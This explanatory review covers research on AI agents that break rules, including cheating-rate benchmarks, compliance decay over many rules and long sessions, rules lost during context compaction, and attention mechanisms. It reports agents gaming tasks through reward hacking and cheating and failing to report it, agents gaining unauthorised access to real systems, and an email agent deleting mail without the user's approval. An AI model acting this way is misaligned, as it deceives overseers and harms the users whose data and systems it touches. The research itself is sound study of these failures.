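A high cheating rate is evidence of overriding instructions only if the agent was told not to cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The *Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on what it calls "ordinary tasks". The rates range from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent.

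Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using, which is bad conduct even if no rule forbids it. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, and its public description mentions no rule against cheating, so the cheating rates are better read as a measure of what agents do by default than of how often they override a rule.

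The same caution applies to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that every model tested for cheating attempted it and that the models did not reliably report what they had done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a METR collection, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. An agent can act against a user's intention without breaking a rule the user wrote down, and a list of known incidents can't show how common such behaviour is.

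Models differ greatly in Gray Swan's figures. Reinforcement learning is a standard part of training frontier models, so the low rates for some of them suggest that it doesn't inevitably make agents cheat often. The results are less useful for ranking the best models, because the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8.

### Misunderstanding, priorities and training

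An agent may break a rule because it has misunderstood the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An agent that believed it was in a simulation could attack a real system, thinking it was part of the exercise.

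Agents may also break a rule because they forget it. METR left one task out of its count because the agents used programming operations that the instructions had forbidden, and it couldn't tell whether this was a learned way of raising the score or a lapse. The same uncertainty applies to the omissions in Harness-IF.

Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for some of o3's behaviour. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat on a different task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was acceptable. Because METR asked after o3 had made the plan, the "no" answers show that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it had recognised it before acting.

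An agent might also understand a rule but give the task priority. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cybersecurity incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning means finding justifications for a conclusion that suits one's goal. In a separate benchmark that Rogero cites, 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and the models often presented the cheat as legitimate problem-solving. The effect of letting GPT-5 quit also fits this explanation, because the option to quit gave the agent an acceptable way to end the task without passing the tests.

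Training towards the forbidden result could explain such a priority. METR suggests that its tests are probably more like the environments where developers train models to get high scores than those where they train them to follow instructions. An agent might then obey a ban on cheating when it is in a conversation but ignore the ban in a scored coding task, much as Baum predicts.

What a model is told during training may also matter. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable, so that rewarding a successful cheat doesn't also reward disobedience. Rogero reports that this reduced the wider misbehaviour that otherwise followed learning to cheat, although the method has gaps and researchers don't yet fully understand why it works.

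## How compliance falls with more rules and longer sessions

In most of the experiments where a written rule overrode a default, the agent started with a fresh session and faced only a few choices where rules and defaults conflicted. In real projects, programmers often add rules to a context file over months, and they may keep one session open for hours while the agent writes many functions. Compliance often falls under these conditions, a pattern called decay.

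When people blame "long context" for falling compliance, they may mean the number of rules in force, the number of tokens in the prompt, the number of conversation turns, or the amount of work the agent has already produced. These tend to grow together in a real session, but they can grow separately. Thirty short rules take up only a few hundred tokens, a long error log can add thousands of tokens in one step, and one request can lead to twenty functions without another message from the user. The difference matters in practice because shortening a context file won't help much if the problem is the length of the session.

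### Following each rule and following all of them

If an agent follows each rule 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of following all N rules is 0.95ᴺ. That is 60 percent for 10 rules, 13 percent for 40 and less than 2 percent for 80. With many rules, an agent can therefore be reliable on each one and still almost never follow all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in Harness-IF, following 85.9 percent of rules. At that rate, and again assuming independent mistakes, it would follow all 20 rules in a set of 20 only about 5 percent of the time.

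In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured how often models follow every rule at once. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked each essay against every rule. The table gives the percentage of essays that broke no rule. Each figure is based on 160 essays.

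| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model wrote an essay that followed every rule. This is largely because each rule adds another small chance of failure. Models that scored zero with 80 rules may still have followed each one about 95 percent of the time.

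But having more rules to break explains only part of the fall. Sonnet 5's score with 10 rules implies that it followed each one about 99.4 percent of the time. At that rate, it would have followed all 40 rules in 77 percent of the essays, but it did so in only 24 percent, which implies a rate of about 96.5 percent per rule. These estimates are rough because they assume that mistakes are independent.

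Eliav also reports that compliance still collapses by 80 rules when only the five fixed rules are scored. The number of fixed rules stayed the same, so adding other rules must have made the fixed ones harder to follow. The model may have lost track of them, or the rules may have interfered with one another. For example, it is harder to stay within a word limit when an essay has to include dozens of specific words.

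Harada and colleagues had earlier found that the chance of satisfying every instruction falls roughly exponentially as the number of instructions grows (cited in Ma and Liu, 2025, *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*). A constant success rate per rule would produce an exponential fall. Compliance fell faster than that in Eliav's experiment, perhaps because it used many more rules.

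The format and location of the rules made little consistent difference. Eliav presented them as a markdown list, plain text, prose or a table, and with 80 rules every model was at or near zero in all four formats. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points but lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

Eliav did not record what the models wrote without the rules, so these results can't show whether learned habits reduce compliance more as the number of rules grows. Most essays would probably contain no exclamation marks anyway, while no model would write the compulsory closing sentence by chance. The closest evidence is Gao and colleagues' formatting test, which compared compliance with instructions that opposed the model's baseline and instructions that matched it. The gap was no larger with three instructions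 than with one, but three are too few to predict what happens with thirty.

### Length and layout of the context file

A context file can be long without containing many rules that apply to the task. McMillan tested whether this kind of length matters by instructing agents to put a `// @tracked` comment at the start of every function. The experiment covered 16,050 functions from 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript web projects, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. McMillan kept the instruction the same and varied four features of the files around it.

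| Feature | Settings | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; plus AGENTS.md; plus two files in subfolders | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

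None of these features had a detectable effect. For length, McMillan calculated a Bayes factor of about 10 in favor of no effect, meaning the results were about 10 times as likely if length had no effect as if it had one. For contradictions, the factor was about 19. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker. Effects above about six percentage points are unlikely, but smaller ones are possible.

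The contradictory rule had no effect, which is surprising because it prohibited such comments in function bodies. The agent may have followed the tracking rule instead because it was more specific and came with a reason, an internal code audit. McMillan did not vary the wording of either rule, so this explanation is untested.

A 500-line file is much longer than the typical file that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found, so most teams don't need to worry about length alone. This is compatible with Eliav's results because McMillan tested one simple rule surrounded by ordinary project information, while Eliav kept adding rules that all applied to the same essay.

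Compliance varied far more with the task than with the file. Agents included the comment in 82.6 and 84.4 percent of functions in two small tasks that usually needed only one function each. In larger tasks, the figure was 72.7 percent for adding a login system, 71.3 percent for building an analytics page and 45.1 percent for reorganising an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of changing existing code. That code had no such comments, and agents may have followed its example. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and McMillan does not conclude that changing code is generally harder than writing it.

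### Compliance as the agent writes more code

Compliance also fell within a session, with the odds dropping by about 5.6 percent on average for each additional function. This was the largest effect McMillan measured apart from the differences between tasks. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test it, so it needs independent replication. Compliance also fell within sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and on the second project.

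Odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of a violation, so a compliance rate of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. Each new function multiplies the odds by 0.944. After 15 more functions, the odds are

9 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 3.79,

and the compliance rate is

3.79 ÷ (1 + 3.79) ≈ 0.79, or 79 percent.

The drop in percentage points depends on the starting rate. An agent that starts at 50 percent would fall to about 30 percent over the same 15 functions.

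The calculation assumes that every function has the same effect, which was not true in the experiment. The rate of decay varied greatly between tasks, as the table shows. Its last column repeats the calculation for each task, always starting from 90 percent so that the results are comparable.

| Task | Odds multiplied by, per function | 90% after 15 more functions |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | 1.005 (no detectable change) | 91% |
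| Sidebar | 0.955 | 82% |
| Analytics page | 0.831 | 36% |
| Average over all tasks | 0.944 | 79% |

Compliance also declined unevenly within a session. About two thirds of the sessions with the rule (756 of 1,150) had at least one function without the comment, and in half of those the first omission came by the fourth function. After that, the agents still included the comment in 55.0 percent of later functions, so the pattern was intermittent rather than a long run of compliance followed by a long run of omissions.

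Average compliance rose again towards the end of long sessions, mainly because the agents had moved on to other kinds of files. At every stage, they usually included the comment in files that define whole pages or layouts. Compliance fell much more steeply than the average in component files, which define smaller parts of a page. On the analytics task, it fell from 98 percent in the first three functions to 66 percent in functions 4 to 15 and 14 percent in functions 16 to 23. On the sidebar task, it fell from 66 to 35 to 24 percent.

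The cause of the decline is also harder to identify because McMillan did not assign the order of the functions at random. Agents may write the main parts of a page first and small helper functions later. A small helper may seem to need a tracking comment less, so some of the decline could come from the kind of function rather than the amount of code before it.

In each session, the agent worked on a single request, with no further messages from the user. The results therefore describe how compliance falls as the agent does more work, though the number of tokens in the session grew at the same time.

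### Compliance over conversation turns

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) examines how compliance changes over the turns of a conversation. The experiment consisted of 4,416 scripted conversations with 12 models, in which the agent investigated a simulated server fault. On the second turn, the user told the agent to read a policy file and acknowledge its eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including the incident ID INC-08453 in every response, and five were prohibitions, including bans on bullet points, code blocks and the word "however".

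The conversation then continued until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident. A program checked the summary against each rule. In one version of the experiment, the agent had only three tools. In another, it also had descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools it didn't need, which added about 10,000 tokens.

Gamage recorded results for individual rules for only four of the models. The table gives compliance rates in percent for some of the rules. Nearly every figure is based on 30 conversations, so a difference of less than about 25 points between two figures could be chance.

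| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Turn 5, extra tools | Turn 16, extra tools | Turn 25, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 | 50 | 43 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 | 97 | 73 | 60 |
| Mistral Large 3, incident ID | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60 | 27 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
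| Qwen 3.5, closing tag | 47 | 40 | 33 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77 | 60 | 63 | 43 | 23 | 40 |
| Nemotron 120B, incident ID | 37 | 97 | 100 | 70 | 77 | 93 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 |

Mistral shows the clearest decline. When it had only the three basic tools, its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, but it included the incident ID every time. Mistral could therefore follow one rule from the policy file and break another in the same summary.

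The extra tool descriptions mostly lowered compliance at the start, so results from that version alone would miss most of the decline. With the extra tools, Mistral's compliance began at 50 percent and fell only to 43 percent by turn 16. By turn 25 it was 20 percent in both versions. Qwen's compliance was already down to 10 percent at turn 5, which left almost no room for further decline.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the results for individual rules don't support such a general claim. All four models followed the bans on headings, first-person pronouns and "however" at least 87 percent of the time at every depth, in both versions. Qwen often left out the required closing tag. Nemotron included the incident ID, also a requirement, in 37 percent of its summaries at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25. Harness-IF doesn't support the claim either,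 since agents there broke requirements slightly more often than prohibitions.

Bullet points were hard to suppress in three of the four models. A list was a natural format for the final request, which asked for a timeline and the components affected. A single bullet anywhere in the summary counted as a violation, so longer summaries had more chances to fail. Gamage did not run the conversations without the policy file, so the results don't show how often each model used bullet points by default.

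Earlier responses may also influence later ones. An agent that has included the incident ID in ten responses has ten examples to copy, while one that has used bullet points has examples of breaking the rule against them. Gamage acknowledges that this could both help maintain compliance with requirements and worsen the decline in compliance with prohibitions. Giving the agent a late request after an artificial history with no violations would show how much compliance still falls without the bad examples.

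Gamage found that failures increased with the number of tokens, and that the number of turns added almost nothing as a predictor. But the content of the tokens matters too. In tests on two other models, Gamage replaced the cloud tools with monitoring tools whose descriptions were slightly longer. The monitoring tools had none of the cloud tools' effect on Llama 3.3 70B and 38 percent of it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simple token limit would therefore be an unreliable way to predict when a rule will fail.

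The conversations were also short by current standards, at most about 35,000 tokens. In a separate experiment by Eliav, five models were at least 98 percent accurate when answering questions about facts in texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. The two studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that models can start breaking a rule well before they lose the ability to find information in their prompts.

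### Models that keep a rule for many turns

Compliance does not always fall as a conversation gets longer. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models one standing rule per conversation, such as a format, a persona or a price limit. Later user messages stayed on topic but did not repeat the rule. A response counted as a success only if it followed the rule and answered the current request. On average, the models succeeded 90.9 percent of the time at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12.

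DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception, with a success rate that was already low at turn 3 (64 percent) and fell to 54 percent by turn 12. The results include two inconsistent sets of averages by rule type, but in both, facts about the user are among the easiest to retain and conditional rules are among the hardest.

Compliance fell somewhat in longer conversations. In a test of the other six models with rules about numbers, formats and conditions, compliance was 94.4 percent at turn 12, 95.8 percent at turn 30 and 90.3 percent at turn 50. There were 72 responses at each depth, so the fall from turn 12 to turn 50 was three responses. In a smaller pilot, compliance fell more between turns 20 and 50, from 92.5 to 82.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 47.5 to 32.5 percent for Gemini.

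Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts and instructions, then filled up to 200 turns with hundreds of words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text. The models retained the key facts and instructions well, better than Ma and Liu had expected. However, the user regularly asked for a summary of the conversation or asked a question that depended on the facts, so the models probably kept repeating the information they had to remember.

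The same models often did less than they were asked to do in a single message. GPT-4o gave five problems in AI alignment when asked for eight, and wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay. These failures occurred in fresh conversations, so conversation length can't explain them.

Gamage's agents had eight rules at once, while those in Zhu and Yuan's main test had one, which could explain part of the difference between the studies. In a small additional test by Zhu and Yuan, models with two standing rules followed both in 26 of 34 responses (76.5 percent), though most of the failures came from Gemini. No study has varied both the number of rules and the number of turns on a large scale.

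### Rules lost when the harness summarises

In all the conversations above, the rule remained in the prompt. In longer sessions, the summary that replaces the history during compaction may leave the rule out.

Meta's director of AI alignment reported that an agent deleted her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case with an email agent built on gpt-oss-120b. The researchers asked it to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

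The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The researchers report that the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8 percent). The 100 sessions are not independent tests, because they came from 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing the instruction was only part of the problem.

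The researchers then inserted 15 different rules into conversations and agent records of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries and other shortened versions kept 17 percent of the rules. This varied widely with the type of session. GPT-5.4-mini kept up to 98 percent in one setting and as little as 6.7 percent in another. With records of 10,000 tokens, the better methods kept about 90 percent in the most favourable setting.

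Summaries usually kept rules from near the end of a conversation more often than rules from near the start. Calling a rule "an important constraint" also helped, but no wording made it survive reliably. Of 126 rules that people had written for real projects, taken from GitHub issues, the best summarization method kept only 28.6 percent.

A small model that read only the user's messages and listed the rules it found captured more than 90 percent of them, so these losses don't mean that the rules were hard to recognise. The ordinary summaries were instead meant to help the agent carry on with the task.

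Stronger models drop fewer rules when they summarise a session, but they still drop some. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Three rules banned copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. The harness, OpenCode, prompted the summarising model to keep constraints that should persist. Even so, the summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

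The losses grew with repeated compaction, because each new summary builds on the previous one. The first summary in a session left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from differences in which models wrote the later summaries. The GPT models lost more rules than Opus, and they probably wrote more of the late summaries because they compacted many times in a session when the harness triggered compaction early.

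The agents in these experiments started cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules did not explain when they started. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary, so the violation could cause the omission.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, mostly to study instructions that users gave along the way. The next summary kept 81 percent of the 269 instructions they found. It lost 6.2 percent of those about what to build, 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues likewise found that rules about process survived least often. An agent can often recover a lost product requirement from the files it has written, but those files rarely show that the user wanted to approve each change.

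The overall survival rate was much higher in the real sessions than in Wang and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that the rules inserted in the tests were unrelated to the surrounding conversation, while the instructions in the sessions concerned the current work. The sessions also came from Claude Code, while the tests mainly used small or older open models.

Claude Code reloads the main CLAUDE.md after compaction, so the rules most at risk are those given only in the conversation, such as "leave the database code alone" in a message from two hours earlier.

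### Forgetting and reversion

If an agent reverts to its default late in a session, the habit may have overridden a rule the agent still has in view, or the rule may have stopped influencing the agent.

The bullet points in Gamage's experiment are probably reversions to habit, since chat models commonly use them in technical summaries. An agent that omits `// @tracked` is also doing what it would do without the instruction, but forgetting the instruction would explain the omission just as well.

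Simple forgetting can even make habits look stronger than they are. Let q be the chance that a rule still influences the agent's choice, and let b be the rate at which the agent would do the same thing without the rule. If the agent follows the rule whenever it has influence, and otherwise behaves as if it had no rule, its compliance rate is

c = q + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose q falls from 95 to 70 percent over a long session. For a rule the agent never follows by chance (b = 0), compliance also falls from 95 to 70 percent. For a rule it would follow 90 percent of the time anyway (b = 0.9), compliance falls only from 99.5 to 97 percent. The gap between the two rules grows from 4.5 to 27 points, even though q is the same for both and the agent's habits have not become stronger.

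In this formula, q equals the share of would-be violations that a rule prevents. To show that habits grow stronger in long sessions, researchers would have to find that q falls faster for rules that oppose a habit than for other rules. None of these experiments measured that, because McMillan tested only one rule and Gamage had no baselines.

Gamage's results suggest that Mistral did not lose access to the whole file. All eight rules came from that file on the same turn, so if Mistral had lost it, the incident ID should have disappeared from its responses when the ban on bullet points failed. The ban must have failed for a more specific reason, such as the strength of the habit or the examples in earlier responses.

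As a more direct test for forgetting, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation at each of the 79 failures in their main test and asked the model to state its current instructions. In 70 cases (88.6 percent), it could still state the rule it had broken. Excluding Gemini, it could do so in 27 of 32 cases. In most of these failures, then, the model had not completely lost the rule, although a direct question may also bring back a rule that had no influence on the previous response.

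The results were less clear in a smaller check of 70 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in six of ten cases but stated it in only one, and in at least one case it refused to say what its instructions were. Failing to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten it.

A model that breaks a rule it remembers has not necessarily reverted to a learned habit. At turn 50, the six models other than Gemini could state every rule about numbers but followed them only 79.2 percent of the time. All five failures involved counting something in the response itself, such as its words, so the models may have miscounted. A return to a chat model's usual style is much easier to recognise in another conversation, where Claude kept up the voice of a formal Victorian letter writer for several turns, then answered an emotional message with "That's a great point! I totally agree".

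McMillan's sessions also suggest that the rule was still available to the agents. Agents that had missed a comment often included it again later, and in sessions where the agent had explicitly mentioned the instruction, 28 percent of the functions still lacked the comment. The later comments don't prove this, because an agent could have copied them from functions it had already written.

Compaction provides the clearest cases of forgetting, because researchers can read the summary and see that the rule is gone. These cases also show how the agent behaves without the rule. In the email experiment, the summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions. The agent held back in 47 of them and deleted emails without approval in the other 28.

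## How instructions and learned habits compete inside the model

In most of the failures Zhu and Yuan examined, the model could still state the rule it had just broken. The rule was in the prompt, but something else influenced the output more. Researchers study this competition mainly in open-weight models, because they can record and change the numbers inside them. Most of these experiments use small models and very short answers, so they are only a rough guide to what happens in a coding agent.

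### A simple model of the competition

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When only two options matter, such as `logger` and `print`, the difference between their scores equals the log-odds of the first, the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the other's. An instruction can change that difference. Let p₀ be the chance that the model follows its default without the instruction, p the chance that it does so with the instruction, and k the strength of the instruction's push against the default. Then

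ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) − k.

Suppose a rule pushes against a default with a strength of 4 (an invented figure), which divides the default's odds by e⁴, or about 55. Without the rule, a default that appears 95 percent of the time looks almost as strong as one that appears 99.9 percent of the time. The rule reduces the first default's odds from 19:1 to about 0.35:1, so that default now appears 26 percent of the time. It reduces the second default's odds from 999:1 to about 18:1, so that default still appears 95 percent of the time.

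By contrast, in the previous section's formula for simple forgetting, a rule prevents the same share of would-be violations however strong the habit is.

In the coding experiments, agents could stop following even very consistent defaults. Zhu and colleagues' agents went from choosing their defaults in 359 of 360 runs to following contrary code in 359 of 360, a shift in log-odds of about 12, or three times the push in the example. How often a default appears without instructions is therefore not enough to predict whether it will hold. The size of the push also matters, and it can vary with the rule, the surrounding code and the task.

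Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how well an instruction can suppress a likely word. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", that each had one natural single-word answer. Rana calculated the probability of that word, then told the model not to use it and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that used it despite the ban (%) |
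|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5.4 |
| 20–40% | 14.1 |
| 40–60% | 21.4 |
| 60–80% | 21.9 |
| 80% or more | 43.9 |

Stronger defaults survived more often, as the formula predicts, but no single value of k fits the whole table. In the last row, the average probability without the ban was about 93 percent, so a violation rate of 44 percent implies a push of about 2.8. The same push would reduce a 50 percent default to about 6 percent, but the observed rate in the middle row was 21 percent.

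The ban's effect varied widely even between prompts with similar starting probabilities. Among the strongest defaults, it lowered the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points where the model obeyed and 19 points where it didn't. Part of that difference is expected, because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the model's most likely answer contained the word. In 27 percent of failures, the ban made the word more likely. Naming the word may have acted as a reminder, although the ban also made the word more likely in 13 percent of successes.

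Rana's prompts also didn't include a replacement for the forbidden word. Avoiding "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is probably harder than following a rule to use `print` instead of `logging`.

### When the prompt contradicts a learned fact

Most research on this kind of competition concerns facts. In a typical experiment, researchers state in the prompt that the capital of France is London, then ask the model for the capital. They call this a conflict between context and parametric knowledge. Early results conflicted. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in existing passages and found that models kept the learned answer about 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models accepted that answer about 96 percent of the time.

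*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes that gap to the quality of the passages and argues that two other conditions also matter: whether the model has already given its own answer, and which source the task tells it to use. To test this, Jeripity Venkata paired each of 450 questions, many about films and books, with a sentence asserting a wrong answer. The table shows how often five models adopted the wrong answer, in percent. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 questions.

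| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

When the models saw only the sentence, they nearly always accepted it. They accepted it less often after giving their own answer, especially for well-known facts. Explicit instructions had the largest effect in most of the models. All five gave the document's answer when told to use only the document, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely gave it when told to rely on their own knowledge.

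The middle columns provide some support for the log-odds formula. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact had appeared in a model's training data. For Claude, ten times as many views multiplied the odds of accepting the wrong answer by about 0.41. If it accepted the wrong answer about an obscure subject 90 percent of the time, it would do so about 79 percent of the time for a subject with ten times the views. The effect was similar in three of the other models but less certain in Gemini.

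However, a model's earlier answer is also part of the context, so the resistance in the middle columns may come partly from a tendency to stay consistent with the conversation. When the prompt only stated GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model accepted the wrong answer 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 84.0 percent when the earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation.

The instruction doesn't always work so well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified beliefs that each of six models stated consistently under several phrasings, then wrote passages that agreed with each belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. They used these passages in five kinds of task.

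Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge hardly affected copying a sentence from the passage. But when the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that matched its knowledge. When the task was to answer only from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2 percent with a matching passage, 71.8 percent with an implausible contradiction and 33.7 percent with a plausible one. GPT-5.2 therefore relied too much on its memory in the first of these two tasks and too much on the passage in the second. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not this general pattern.

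Small changes in wording can also reverse the outcome. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open-weight models 47,299 prompts that each stated a false capital city and then asked for the real one. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. Models also tended to give it more often for countries that are mentioned more frequently, but this effect was clear in only 17 of the 31 models, and not in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

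Replacing the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers by 95 points. Post-training had no consistent effect, lowering the rate by 10 points on average in the Qwen3 models and raising it by 41 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. A model therefore has no fixed balance between memory and context that would predict how it handles a new prompt, let alone a new rule.

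### What attention and feed-forward layers contribute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is about to produce the next one. Each of its several heads gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately and appears to store much of the model's knowledge. Both parts add their output to a running total that determines the final scores, so the push in the log-odds formula is the sum of many contributions.

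The simplest account of a conflict is that some attention heads copy the answer from the prompt while other parts of the model supply the learned answer. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identified "memory heads" and "in-context heads" using a capital-city test that Fouilhé and colleagues later extended. Turning down one memory head switched more than 80 percent of the predictions to the answer in the prompt. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that the two kinds of head had mutually exclusive roles.

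Later experiments contradicted that proposal. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off individual heads in the small model Gemma-2b. When the false claim was a single sentence, switching off any one of four influential heads made the prompt's answer more likely. When a coherent paragraph supported the claim, switching off one of those four heads made the prompt's answer 13 percentage points less likely, and switching off another made it 17 points less likely. A head's effect therefore depends on what earlier parts of the model pass to it.

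This also makes interventions hard to combine. Li and colleagues looked for heads that, when switched off one at a time, made the memorised answer more likely. When the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph, the memorised answer had a probability of 3 percent. Switching off the head with the largest effect raised this to 12 percent, and switching off the top three raised it to 24 percent, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 14 percent.

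Other work also suggests that heads have mixed roles. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that most heads both promote some tokens and suppress others. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found a group of heads that process the context even when it doesn't conflict with what the model has learned, and criticised earlier work for studying each head in isolation.

Rana's experiment, which used an actual instruction, provides evidence about the feed-forward part. Among the strongest defaults, the last feed-forward layer added 12.4 to the forbidden word's score when the model broke the ban and 9.7 when it obeyed. Attention in the same layer subtracted 0.8 when the model broke the ban and 1.2 when it obeyed. Without the ban, the contributions were almost identical in the two groups. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers supply the habit and attention carries the instruction, but measuring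 each part's contribution doesn't prove that either caused the outcome.

Rana then tested for causes by running the model with and without the ban, and copying the running total at one layer from the run without the ban into the run with it. Copying at the first 18 of the 28 layers had almost no effect. Copying at the last layers made the forbidden word up to 38 points more likely in prompts where the model had obeyed the ban, and up to 15 points less likely in prompts where it had not. The instruction's effect must therefore be present in the running total by those late layers. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise found that the memorised answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

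Copying only one layer's attention output changed the word's probability by at most 10 points, so no single attention layer accounted for the effect. Rana didn't run this test on the feed-forward output. The experiment shows roughly where the instruction takes effect, but the claim that feed-forward layers override the instruction is only a plausible interpretation.

### Whether attention to a rule fades

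The most common explanation for declining compliance in long sessions is attention dilution. Because a head's weights add up to 1, more text leaves less weight for each token. If a head spread its attention evenly, the share going to a rule file of P tokens followed by t other tokens would be

P ÷ (P + t).

If an attention head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens in the context, a 500-token instruction file would receive 10 percent of it after 4,500 more tokens and 0.5 percent after 99,500. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, so the actual decline could be much smaller, or a head could keep attending to a rule in the file.

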